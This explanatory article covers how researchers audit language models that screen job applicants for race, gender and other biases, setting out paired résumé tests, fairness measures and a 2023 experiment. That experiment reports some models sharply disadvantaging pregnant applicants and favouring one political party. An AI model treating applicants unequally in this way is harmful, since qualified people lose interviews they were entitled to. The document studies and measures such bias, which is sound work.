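# Race and Gender Bias in Language Models That Screen Job Applicants, and Whether Bias Mitigation Hides Other Biases

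## Language models as résumé screeners and the tradition of paired résumé tests

In résumé screening, an employer narrows a large pool of applicants to a number that people can interview. Some employers now use large language models for part of this work. These are programs, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that have learned to write from very large amounts of text. The employer gives the model a résumé and a job description, and the model outputs a decision on whether they match. A résumé also includes names, pronouns, colleges and clubs, which can reveal sensitive attributes, meaning characteristics such as race, gender or political affiliation that should not affect the decision. To test whether a model treats applicants unequally, researchers change the name at the top of a résumé and compare the model's answers. They adapted this method from social scientists, who had long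 used it on human employers.

Employers use software to screen applicants because there are so many of them. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), puts the average job posting at more than 100 candidates. Estimates of how many employers use AI for screening vary widely. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) repeats a common figure of roughly 90%, but qualifies it with "allegedly". *The State of AI in HR 2026*, from SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, gives much lower figures. SHRM surveyed members of its own research panel in December 2025, and 39% reported AI in their HR department, while 27% reported it in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used AI in HR. An SHRM article on the findings lists the most common recruiting uses as writing job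 postings, scheduling interviews, and screening and matching résumés. So at most 27% of these organisations screen résumés with a language model, as far as their HR staff know.

In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which makes widely used screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers (Gao, Jiang and Yan, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, 2026).

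### From prompt to decision

A prompt is the text a user gives a language model, including instructions and any material to work on. Gao and colleagues wrote a simple screening prompt that tells the model to act as a hiring manager, read one job posting and one candidate profile, and decide "whether to advance this candidate to a callback", meaning a first telephone interview. The posting gives the firm, job title, place and date, and the profile gives the candidate's name, education and past jobs. The model may answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words, to zero so that the same prompt should produce the same answer each time.

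Commercial products add steps to this basic process. According to Lever's own *Talent Fit AI Brief*, Lever first anonymises the résumé, then sends it with the job description to a language model instructed to act as a recruiter and to disregard age, race, gender and disability. Spark Hire describes an AI review that scores applicants on each job requirement, gives each an overall score and ranks them. The employer can check the results by hand or let the software move suitable candidates to the next step.

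The type of answer a model is asked for affects what an audit can find. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) compares shortlist-or-reject decisions, scores from 0 to 100, and choices between two résumés. The cutoff score that best reproduced each model's own shortlist-or-reject decisions ranged from 53 to 73, so a score of 60 can go with a shortlisting from one model and a rejection from another. Scores can also change when the decision does not. One model, MiniMax-M3, gave a résumé for a software engineering job a mean score of 72.0. The mean fell to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications and rose to 81.2 when they added three preferred ones, but the recommendation stayed the same. A yes-or-no test can therefore miss a preference that shifts scores but rarely changes the decision. In side-by-side comparisons, the order of the résumés can affect the result. With two of the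 models, the stronger résumé won less than half the time when it came first in the prompt, and an auditor who never swapped the order could mistake that for a preference between applicants.

### Learning from past hires and learning from text

Screening software is older than language models. *AutoScreen-FW* (2026) lists support vector machines and random forests among the earlier methods. Both are statistical methods that learn a rule from examples, which in hiring often come from the employer's own files.

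Amazon built the best-known program of this type. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool that Showed Bias Against Women*, drew on five people familiar with the project. A team had worked since 2014 on software that gave applicants one to five stars, training it on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. By 2015 the company had realised that the ratings for software developers and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The program marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as Goodman recounts in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, and it also marked down graduates of certain women's colleges. Amazon edited the program to treat such terms as neutral. But by early 2017 it had abandoned the tool, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*,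 because it could not ensure that the program would not learn other ways to discriminate.

A language model needs none of the employer's records, since its developer trains it before any employer uses it, in two broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives it enough general knowledge to read a résumé for a job it wasn't specifically trained on, but it also learns patterns from the society that produced the text, such as which names appear beside which occupations. In post-training, the developer shapes how the model behaves with users by training it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers. The developer can use this stage to make the model treat applicants more equally, but examples or ratings that favor one group can also introduce a new bias.

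Gao and colleagues propose that models learn a preference for White-sounding names from pre-training text and that post-training has since counteracted it, overcorrecting in some models. They infer this by comparing finished models of different ages. They did not compare any one model before and after post-training, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

### Fictitious applicants and real employers

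Ordinary employment data are a poor guide to discrimination because employers see more than researchers do. Two workers who look alike in a survey may look different to a manager, so a gap in hiring could come from race or from something the survey left out. Some researchers have instead sent trained actors to job interviews, but the actors know the purpose of the study and no two are alike. Fictitious résumés avoid both problems because the researcher controls everything on them and assigns the names at random. Researchers in the United Kingdom had run tests of this kind since at least 1970.

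Most audits of language models follow the design of a later American experiment. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago between July 2001 and May 2002, for jobs in sales, administrative support, clerical work and customer service. They sent two stronger and two weaker résumés to most advertisers. At each quality level, one résumé had a name such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker and the other had a name such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones. The economists counted callbacks, meaning calls or e-mails inviting the applicant to an interview.

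Of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names, 9.65% received callbacks, compared with 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. That is a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or a 50% higher callback rate for White-sounding names, about the same increase as eight additional years of experience would have brought. A stronger résumé also seemed to help Black applicants less. It raised the callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79% for White-sounding names, which was borderline statistically significant (p = 0.056), and from 6.19% to 6.70% for Black-sounding names, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

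Employers treated the two groups equally in about 88% of the advertisements, nearly always because they called nobody. They favoured the White-sounding names in 8.4% and the Black-sounding names in 3.5%. The whole gap therefore comes from about 12% of the advertisements, so most outcomes can be equal even when the unequal ones clearly favour one group.

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), ran the experiment on a scale that let them examine single companies. They applied to 108 of the largest American firms, for up to 125 entry-level jobs at each, every job in a different county. A job received up to eight applications, in pairs a day or two apart, with a distinctively White name on one member of each pair and a distinctively Black name on the other. The total came to 83,643. Within 30 days employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with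 White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. After adjustment for other characteristics the gap is 2.1 percentage points, or 9% of the rate for Black names. (Gao and colleagues cite it as 1.6 points; the journal article has 2.1.)

Much of the drop in the relative gap, from 50% in the earlier result to 9%, reflects a higher overall contact rate. Employers contacted nearly three times as large a share of applicants as in 2001 and 2002, while the gap in percentage points shrank by only about a third. The two figures also come from different employers and different jobs.

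The average concealed wide differences between firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, and expected no more than 5% of that list to be mistaken. Men and women had the same chance of a contact overall, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women, and the gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points across companies. An auditor who saw only the average would have reported no gender discrimination. The economists concluded that screening software probably did not cause the differences between firms, because the gaps varied little between the outside companies that run the firms' hiring websites.

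The experiment also tested characteristics other than race and gender. Applicants over 40 lost 0.6 points. Membership in an LGBTQ club, membership in a political club and gender-neutral pronouns made no significant difference, according to *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre that helped fund the work. Only about 4% of the applications named a political club, so the experiment could have missed a modest penalty.

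### What a name signals

Employers in both experiments had to infer race from the applicant's name, so the choice of names was critical. Bertrand and Mullainathan used the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979 to pick first names that were much more common among babies of one race than the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race they associated with it. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many respondents did not identify as Black. They preferred names to a signal such as membership in a minority organisation because they thought an affiliation would convey more than race.

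Names also convey more than race, most obviously social class. Among babies with the White female names in the experiment, an average of 91.7% had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 61.0% for the Black female names. Employers might have reacted to this presumed background. To test this, Bertrand and Mullainathan ranked the names within each race and gender group by callback rate and by mothers' education. If class drove the callbacks, names associated with better-educated mothers should have received more of them. The correlation was negative in all four groups, but not statistically significant in any.

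With at most nine names per group, this test is weak, and it leaves open whether employers associate all Black-sounding names equally with a lower class. An address in a wealthier neighbourhood raised callbacks, but not more for applicants with Black-sounding names. If those names had mainly suggested poverty, we would expect the address to help those applicants more. Kline and colleagues used 19 first names per group and found no significant differences in contact rates among names of the same race and sex. The evidence therefore favours race as the main signal, but it covers only distinctive names, which many Black applicants do not have.

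These names appear in a language model's pre-training data alongside schools, places and occupations, so a gap between names in the model's answers needs the same caution. Fabris and colleagues point out that the languages on a résumé can also correlate heavily with a migration background. A detail like this, from which a sensitive attribute can be inferred, is called a proxy cue, and it remains on the résumé after the name is removed.

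### The same test on a language model

An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice. Both field experiments therefore sent each employer different résumés and relied on random assignment to even out the differences. A language model that receives each résumé in a separate prompt has no record of the previous one, so a researcher can submit two copies that differ only in the name. This is a paired résumé test, and two copies that receive different decisions form a discordant pair. Gao and colleagues built 24,024 such pairs from 6,006 job postings, using names from both field experiments. The test is more controlled than a field experiment but somewhat less realistic, because it measures a model under the researcher's prompt, while an employer may use another prompt or have a recruiter review the answers.

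*Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Veldanda, Grob and colleagues, 2023) tested chatbots with the names from the 2004 study and added parental leave, pregnancy and political affiliation. It also raised a complication specific to models, which is that developers sanitise them, meaning that they change them to stop them from showing bias. Developers would naturally start with race and gender, the most obvious attributes. Anyone who wants to rely on a sanitised model therefore needs to know how an auditor can detect unequal treatment, and whether equal treatment by race and gender is any reason to expect the same for pregnancy, politics or an attribute that nobody thought to test.

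## The true positive rate gap and what it measures

When a model answers yes or no on whether a résumé fits a job, a yes to a fitting résumé is a true positive and a no is a false negative. For a résumé that does not fit, a yes is a false positive and a no is a true negative. A false negative deprives a suitable applicant of an interview, while a false positive mostly wastes the employer's time.

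The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of fitting résumés that receive a yes. In symbols, let Y be 1 for a résumé that fits and 0 for one that does not. Let Ŷ be 1 when the model answers yes and 0 when it answers no, and let A be the applicant's group. Then, for a group g,

TPR(g) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = g)

This is the probability of a yes, given that the résumé fits and the applicant belongs to group g. The TPR gap between groups 1 and 2 is

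TPR gap = TPR(1) − TPR(2)

Veldanda and colleagues used this difference as their main measure of bias and called it the "equal opportunity gap". The name comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which proposed that a fair model should have the same true positive rate in every group and called this condition equal opportunity. In its main example, lending, people who would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. The condition does not restrict how the lender treats people who would default.

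### Why the measure counts only applicants who fit

The common standard at the time was demographic parity, under which a model must accept the same share of each group, whether or not the applicants are qualified. The matching measure is the selection rate gap:

selection rate gap = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 2)

Hardt and colleagues had two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by accepting qualified members of one group and unqualified members of the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each group. This can happen without bad intent, because a model trained on few examples from a group may be unable to identify that group's qualified members. Second, demographic parity rules out a perfect model whenever one group contains a larger share of qualified people. Equal opportunity always allows a perfect model, because such a model has a true positive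 rate of 100% in every group.

They also defined a stricter condition, equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The true negative rate, the share of non-fitting résumés that receive a no, is one minus the false positive rate. A model therefore satisfies equalised odds when its TPR gap and its true negative rate gap are both zero.

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to model a lender who profits from any borrower with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cutoff score that ignored race earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, but it produced a large TPR gap because Black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than White or Asian ones. With a separate cutoff for each group, the lender could close that gap and keep 92.8% of the maximum profit. Meeting equalised odds would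 keep 80.2%, and meeting demographic parity would keep 69.8%.

The researchers also argued that requiring equal true positive rates gives lenders an incentive to improve their models. When a model predicts poorly for a small group, its mistakes normally harm qualified members of that group, who can do nothing to improve the model. A lender that must equalise true positive rates bears the cost of those mistakes instead, and can reduce it by collecting better data.

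The argument applies fairly well to hiring, except that a model could approve unqualified men, reject unqualified women and still have a TPR gap of zero. This would give the men an advantage, because they would get interviews that may lead to jobs. Veldanda and colleagues therefore also measured true negative rate gaps.

### A worked example

Suppose an auditor has 200 résumés that fit a job and 200 that do not. The auditor makes two copies of each, one with a White-sounding name and one with a Black-sounding name, and submits all 800 to a model.

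| | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes to fitting résumés | 180 of 200 (90%) | 170 of 200 (85%) | TPR gap: 5 points |
| No to non-fitting résumés | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) | True negative rate gap: 0 |
| Yes to all résumés | 200 of 400 (50%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | Selection rate gap: 2.5 points |

The model fails both equal opportunity and equalised odds, because the true positive rates differ. The selection rate gap is only half the TPR gap because half of the résumés do not fit, and on those the model treated the two names equally. If s is the share of résumés that fit, and it is the same for both names, then

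selection rate gap = s × TPR gap + (1 − s) × false positive rate gap

If one résumé in ten were suitable, the same model would have a selection rate gap of only 0.5 points, even though it would treat suitable Black applicants no better. An auditor who reports only selection rates can therefore shrink a gap of this kind by adding unsuitable résumés to the test.

The two terms in the formula can also cancel. Suppose the model had approved 150 fitting and 50 non-fitting résumés with Black-sounding names. Both groups would then have a 50% selection rate, which satisfies demographic parity, but the TPR gap would be 15 points. This is the first objection to demographic parity: the model can satisfy it while being worse at telling suitable applicants from unsuitable ones in one of the groups.

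American regulators have traditionally compared selection rates as a ratio, which in the example is 47.5 / 50, or 0.95. The four-fifths rule comes from 1978 guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against employment discrimination. In the EEOC (2024) text, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact, meaning a disproportionate effect on one group. The guidelines treat this as a rule of thumb, so a smaller difference can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

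The model passes easily with a ratio of 0.95. It would still pass if it approved only 140 of the 200 fitting résumés with Black-sounding names, which would lower the ratio to exactly 0.80 and widen the TPR gap to 20 points. The rule allows a much smaller gap in points when few applicants succeed. The gap of 3.2 points in Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment corresponds to a ratio of 0.67, and the gap of 2.1 points in Kline and colleagues' experiment corresponds to 0.92. A ratio and a difference in points can therefore rank the same two audits differently, and readers need the underlying rates to interpret either.

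The four-fifths rule is also losing its official status. The EEOC has approved a final rule that rescinds the guidelines, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 and that employers remain liable for disparate impact under Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. Before the vote, the National Law Review quoted the EEOC's summary of the plan, under which other agencies could keep applying the guidelines.

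### Counting discordant pairs

With paired copies, an auditor can work out the TPR gap from the discordant pairs alone. Each of the n fitting résumés produces one of four results. Let a be the number of pairs in which both copies receive a yes, and d the number in which both receive a no. Let b be the number in which only the White-sounding copy receives a yes, and c the number in which only the Black-sounding copy does. The true positive rate is then (a + b) / n for White-sounding names and (a + c) / n for Black-sounding names. Subtracting one from the other removes a:

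TPR gap = (b − c) / n

In the example, b is 14 and c is 4, so the gap is (14 − 4) / 200, or 5 percentage points. The other 182 pairs, 166 with two yeses and 16 with two noes, affect the gap only by counting toward n.

*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) defines bias in a paired test more generally, as the average difference between a model's output for the male and female versions of each application. If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, and the average covers only fitting résumés, this equals the true positive rate gap. The result depends on what the researcher changes between the two versions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel changed names, pronouns, titles such as "Mr.", family terms such as "daughter", and clubs open to only one gender. A test that changes only the name may find a smaller gap in the same model.

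The formula also has a weakness because b and c offset each other. The gap is 5 points whether they are 10 and 0 or 30 and 20. In the first case, the name changed the decision on 5% of the fitting résumés, always in the same direction. In the second, it changed 25% of the decisions, and 20 applicants were rejected because of a White-sounding name. The same problem can affect the non-fitting résumés. The model approved 20 of them under each name, but these could be the same 20 résumés or 40 different ones. An audit should therefore report b and c separately. Both counts are also needed to test whether a gap could be due to chance.

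A paired test can detect unequal treatment without information about which résumés fit the job. The selection rate gap for paired copies is calculated in the same way as the true positive rate gap, but over all the pairs, and a discordant pair is unequal treatment whether or not the résumé fits. An auditor who knows which résumés fit can also tell who loses by the unequal treatment. A model that rejects suitable Black applicants and one that accepts unsuitable White applicants may have the same selection rate gap, but they do different kinds of harm and need different fixes.

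### What it means for a résumé to fit

Someone has to decide which résumés fit, and the value they assign to Y is called the label. Hardt and colleagues warned that the label "might in itself be unreliable or biased". Employers have no outcome as clear as whether a borrower eventually repays a loan, so researchers use substitutes, and a TPR gap means something different with each.

The easiest label to obtain is the occupation a résumé came from. Veldanda and colleagues used 334 résumés from the website livecareer.com, counted each as a fit for the category the website had filed it under (information technology, teaching or construction), and checked a sample by hand. This label does not distinguish good teachers from bad ones. A TPR gap on it means that the model more often rejects members of one group for work they already do, which is a serious failure because the correct answer is so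 obvious. A gap of zero is less reassuring, because real screening often involves applicants from the same occupation with similar records, and a name could plausibly matter more when the decision is close.

An expert's judgement is closer to what employers want to know, but the expert may be biased too. Fabris and colleagues describe evidence that stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees. They also point out that when developers treat existing patterns of promotion as "ground truth", their models reinforce the lack of diversity in senior jobs.

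Past hiring decisions are the most problematic label. An employer learns how well people perform only if it hires them, as Isley and colleagues note, so its records don't show which rejected applicants would have done well. Suppose 100 men and 100 women are equally capable of a job, and managers hired 50 of the men and 30 of the women. If "fits" means "was hired", a model that picks exactly those 80 people has a true positive rate of 100% for both groups and a TPR gap of zero. Measured against actual ability, its true positive rates are 50% for men and 30% for women. The biased label hides this gap, and the more closely a model copies the managers' decisions, the better it appears to perform.

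Isley and colleagues tested how a model picks up a bias like this. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with an admissions score from 4 to 20 that they treated as correct. They then raised the men's scores and lowered the women's by the same average amount, trained a statistical model on the altered scores, and compared its predictions for male and female versions of each application. By their formula, each point of adjustment should add about 1.8 points to the model's preference for the male version, and the preference they measured broadly matched. The model was not given gender as a separate input, but it still learned the bias because gender could be identified almost perfectly from the numerical summaries of the application texts.

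The paired test could detect this bias because both copies of an application share one label, and even a wrong label favors neither copy. Label errors still affect which pairs enter the TPR gap. If a tenth of the résumés labeled as fitting do not fit, the measured gap is nine-tenths of the true TPR gap plus one-tenth of the false positive rate gap. In the worked example, that would lower the measured gap from 5 points to 4.5.

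### Gaps between real groups

Researchers measured TPR gaps in job classification before they had chatbots to test. For *Bias in Bios* (2019), De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues collected 397,340 short English biographies from the web. These covered 28 occupations, of which professor was the most common (118,400 biographies) and rapper the least (1,406). The researchers removed the first sentence of each biography, which states the person's occupation, and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from the rest. They took each person's gender from the pronouns, then calculated a separate TPR gap for each occupation on about 99,000 biographies held out from training.

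The simplest classifier, which used only which words a biography contained, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. The gap went the other way in occupations with more women than men. Across occupations, the gap in women's favour correlated with the share of women in the occupation, at 0.85 for this classifier and 0.86 and 0.82 for two more complex ones. Averaging over all 28 occupations would have partly cancelled out the positive and negative gaps, which is a good reason to report each occupation separately.

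A gap that follows the existing imbalance also makes it worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues proved this from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for reversing a conditional probability:

women's share of true positives = women's share of the occupation × (women's TPR / overall TPR)

If women are a minority and have the lower true positive rate, the last factor is below one and their share falls. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of the surgeons whom the classifier identified correctly. If a second screening step had the same true positive rates, their share would drop to about 9%. The researchers simulated ten such rounds, passing only the people correctly identified in each round to the next, and the imbalance kept growing.

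These gaps compare biographies of real men and women, which differ in more than pronouns. To test the effect of pronouns, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped pronouns and titles for those of the other gender. The predicted occupation changed for between 4.6% and 12.2% of the biographies, depending on the classifier. For example, the simplest classifier identified some female rappers correctly only when their biographies used male pronouns. With the original pronouns, it had classified 14.7% of these women as models. When the researchers instead deleted names, pronouns and titles, the TPR gaps shrank but some remained very large. The remaining text still contained words such as "husband" and "mother", and men and women may also specialise in different parts of the same occupation or describe their work differently.

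The swap shows what a classifier would predict if the same biography had used the other gender's pronouns. The researchers point out that the prediction might differ if the person were actually of the other gender, since someone who had lived as a man might have a different career and describe it in different words. A paired résumé test has the same limit, because it isolates the effect of the signal the auditor changed and misses any disadvantage that comes from the rest of the résumé, such as a career break that is more common among women. A comparison of real applicants includes both effects but cannot separate them.

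Hardt and colleagues proved a more general version of this last point. They compared a model that uses group membership to improve its predictions with one that uses only a relevant feature, such as income, that differs between groups. Most people would object more to the first model. But the researchers constructed cases in which both models produce the same statistical relationship between group, score and outcome, so no measure based only on those three can distinguish them. A paired test can distinguish them, because changing only the group changes the first model's score but not the second's. Partly for this reason, the researchers recommended their measure for finding possible problems, not for proving fairness.

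Unlike a model that screens résumés for one vacancy, the classifiers in *Bias in Bios* chose among 28 occupations. They also learned directly from biographies in which most surgeons were men. A language model that screens résumés has usually had no such training, so its gaps may not follow the same pattern. Researchers have since applied the data and the measure to language models. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) trained language models further on the biographies and computed the TPR gap between "he" and "she" biographies for each occupation. It also separately tested which pronouns the models preferred for each occupation, to compare bias from earlier training with bias in the final task.

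### When the measures must conflict

An employer usually has to choose between measures because it cannot satisfy all of them at once when groups differ in their base rate, the share of applicants who fit, as groups of real applicants often do.

Suppose half of the applicants in group 1 fit a job but only a fifth of those in group 2 do, perhaps because of unequal access to training. A model approves 90% of the fitting and 10% of the non-fitting applicants in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds. But its selection rates are 50% and 26%, a ratio of 0.52, which is well below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Its precision, the share of approved applicants who fit the job, is 90% in group 1 (45 of every 50 approved) but only 69% in group 2 (18 of every 26). A recruiter who noticed this would have a reason to trust the model's approvals less for applicants from group 2.

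The employer could raise precision in group 2 to 90% by cutting that group's false positive rate from 10% to 2.5%. But then an unsuitable applicant from group 1 would be four times as likely to get through as one from group 2, and the model would no longer satisfy equalised odds. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) states the general result that when base rates differ between groups and a model cannot separate the two classes perfectly, the groups cannot have equal precision for both yeses and noes as well as equal false positive and false negative rates.

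*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar theorem for models that give scores. It considers three conditions. The first is calibration within each group, meaning that about 70% of the applicants with a score of 70% should fit the job, whichever group they belong to. The second is that applicants who fit should have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that applicants who don't fit should also have the same average score in both groups. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any method of scoring, including a human recruiter's.

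A dispute over COMPAS, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will be arrested again, prompted much of this work. Critics found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than White defendants. Its defenders replied that a given score meant the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues explain that the two sides were measuring different conditions, so both could be right. The researchers do not recommend one condition over another, and mathematics alone cannot settle the choice, because it depends on which errors matter most and to whom.

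The conflict does not arise in a paired résumé test. Both copies of a résumé have the same label, so the base rates are equal, and a model that ignored the name would have no gap on any of these measures. If such a test finds a TPR gap, the developer cannot defend it as an unavoidable result of being fair in some other sense. That defence may be valid for an employer's real applicants, but judging it requires knowing the base rates, which depend on the label.

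## The 2023 experiment on race, gender, pregnancy and political affiliation

Veldanda and colleagues released their experiment in October 2023, when the chatbots they tested had been public for less than a year. That December they presented it as *Investigating Hiring Bias in Large Language Models* (2023) at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The developers have replaced those models many times since, so the numbers below describe the 2023 versions. People still cite the experiment because it found almost equal treatment by race and gender, but very large gaps by pregnancy and political party in one of the models.

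### Résumés, names and flags

The résumés came from a public collection of 2,484 in 24 job categories. AI companies limited how many requests a researcher could send, so the team began with three categories in which women hold very different shares of jobs. According to American labour statistics for 2022, women held 73.3% of jobs in education, training and libraries, 26.7% in computing and mathematics, and 4.2% in construction and extraction. Judging by the percentages in the paper, 120 of the 334 résumés were from information technology (IT), 102 from teaching and 112 from construction.

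The résumés in the collection had no names or addresses, so the researchers could add these details themselves. They made four versions of each résumé, one each for a White woman, a Black woman, a White man and a Black man. Each version had a name from Bertrand and Mullainathan's lists, matching pronouns and an e-mail address. This gave 1,336 baseline résumés.

They then added attribute flags to copies of these résumés. For parental leave, they wrote that the applicant had spent the past two years on "an extended period of maternity/paternity leave" to care for two children until they could start nursery school. For pregnancy, they added "Please note that I am currently pregnant" to the end of the résumé, for women only. For political affiliation, they added a sentence naming one of the two parties, "I am proud to actively support the Democratic/Republican Party through my volunteer work".

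The wording about leave followed advice from career websites. The researchers knew that applicants rarely mention a pregnancy or a political party on a résumé, and they described these two flags as stress tests. They added that hiring software might collect this information from other sources, such as social media.

The researchers set the temperature to zero and asked the model whether the résumé was "appropriate for" a named job category, with instructions to answer only yes or no. The main comparison covered OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, Google's Bard and the first version of Anthropic's Claude.

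For each attribute, the researchers compared the true positive rates of two groups: White and Black names, men and women, women with and without the leave flag, women with and without the pregnancy flag, and Democrats and Republicans. They highlighted gaps above 15%, which in their charts means 15% of the higher group's rate. This is somewhat stricter than the four-fifths rule's 20%. They also ran Fisher's exact test on each gap, which calculates how often randomly dividing the same yeses and noes between the two groups would produce a difference at least as large. They counted a gap as statistically significant if that probability was 5% or less. They chose the models, job categories, flags and measures in advance, and adjusted the prompt only to improve accuracy, so that they could not pick the set-up with the most striking gaps.

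### Small gaps on race and gender, large ones on the flags

Bard classified 94.4% of the résumés correctly and GPT-3.5 93.6%. Claude classified only 68.2% correctly, mostly because it approved too many résumés that did not fit the job. Its accuracy and its F1 score, which combines precision with the true positive rate, imply that it approved roughly 93% of the fitting résumés and 44% of the others.

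The table gives the TPR gaps for Claude and Bard in percentage points. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| | Claude: IT | Claude: teaching | Claude: construction | Bard: IT | Bard: teaching | Bard: construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Gender | 0.4 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Maternity leave | 5.8* | 6.4 | 15.2* | 0.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
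| Pregnancy | 27.9* | 30.4* | 44.6* | 2.0 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Party | 47.1* | 38.7* | 33.9* | 1.6 | 7.4 | 1.5 |

Each gender had 240 versions of the 120 IT résumés, so Claude's gender gap for IT amounts to one answer. Its pregnancy gap for the same job amounts to 67 answers out of 240. The published gaps have no plus or minus sign, but according to the text, Claude disadvantaged pregnant women and women who had taken leave, and it favoured Democrats.

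GPT-3.5 also treated applicants almost equally across race and gender. Its gaps in true positive rate and true negative rate add up to no more than 2.5 points in any of the three job categories. The researchers found only one bias in its true positive rates, a 30-point gap in favour of Democrats among teachers.

Veldanda and colleagues found the results for race and gender surprising. They wrote that developers were known from public statements to have "sanitized" these models, and that it would "stand to reason" that the developers had covered at least the most obvious attributes. They did not test this conjecture. They had no version of any model from before such training, and no record of which attributes a developer had worked on. Bard's results complicate the explanation, because its gaps were also small on attributes that few people test. The researchers took this as a sign that developers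 can train a model to withstand those biases too, but added that Bard might be biased on attributes they had not included.

### What the true positive rate missed in GPT-3.5

The appendix shows that the pregnancy flag changed GPT-3.5's answers a great deal, although true positive rates alone showed no problem. The selection rate gap between women with and without the flag was 28.5 points for IT, 31.7 for teaching and 23.1 for construction, all statistically significant. The gaps in true positive rate and true negative rate added up to 41.5, 44.1 and 33.5 points. Since the true positive rate gaps were small, nearly all of each total came from résumés that did not fit the job.

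The paper does not state the direction of the effect, but the model's accuracy shows that the pregnancy flag increased wrong approvals. Without flags, GPT-3.5 gave the wrong answer about 6% of the time. Two-thirds of the questions paired a résumé with a job it did not fit, so even if every error had been a wrong yes, the model would have approved only about 10% of the non-fitting résumés. Removing those few approvals could not produce a gap this large, so the flag must have led GPT-3.5 to approve many pregnant women for jobs outside their field.

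Claude's selection rate gaps on pregnancy were similar in size (31.1, 39.1 and 33.1 points) but opposite in direction, because it rejected more résumés from pregnant applicants, both fitting and non-fitting. An auditor who saw only the size of the gaps, not their direction, could have concluded that the two models were equally biased against pregnant applicants.

GPT-3.5's party gap for teachers shows an even stranger effect. Republicans who were teachers received 30 points fewer approvals than Democrats who were teachers, yet the selection rate gap over all résumés was only 10.8 points. The published figures are consistent only if the false positive gap ran the other way, with Republicans from other fields about 29 points *more* likely to be approved for teaching:

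0.305 × 30 − 0.695 × 29 ≈ −11 points

Here 0.305 is the share of the 334 résumés that came from teachers. So GPT-3.5 approved Republicans for teaching more often overall, but also rejected more of those who were qualified. Comparing selection rates would have suggested a bias in favour of Republicans.

GPT-3.5's true negative rates also differed with maternity leave, though much less. The two gaps together were between 5 and 13 points. The paper's main results on true positive rates list only a party gap for GPT-3.5, but NYU Tandon's account of the work, *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023), describes the model as consistently biased on parental leave. This is probably because the university counted wrong approvals, which lower the true negative rate, as well as wrong rejections.

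### All 24 job categories

The researchers later ran Bard and Claude on the full collection. Claude showed the same pattern in almost every job category. Its pregnancy gap was statistically significant in all 24 categories and ranged from 23.2 points in human resources to 66.7 in automobile jobs. Its party gap was significant in every category except automobile jobs and reached 47.5 points for accountants. Maternity leave had a weaker and less consistent effect, which was significant in 19 categories but exceeded 15 points in only five.

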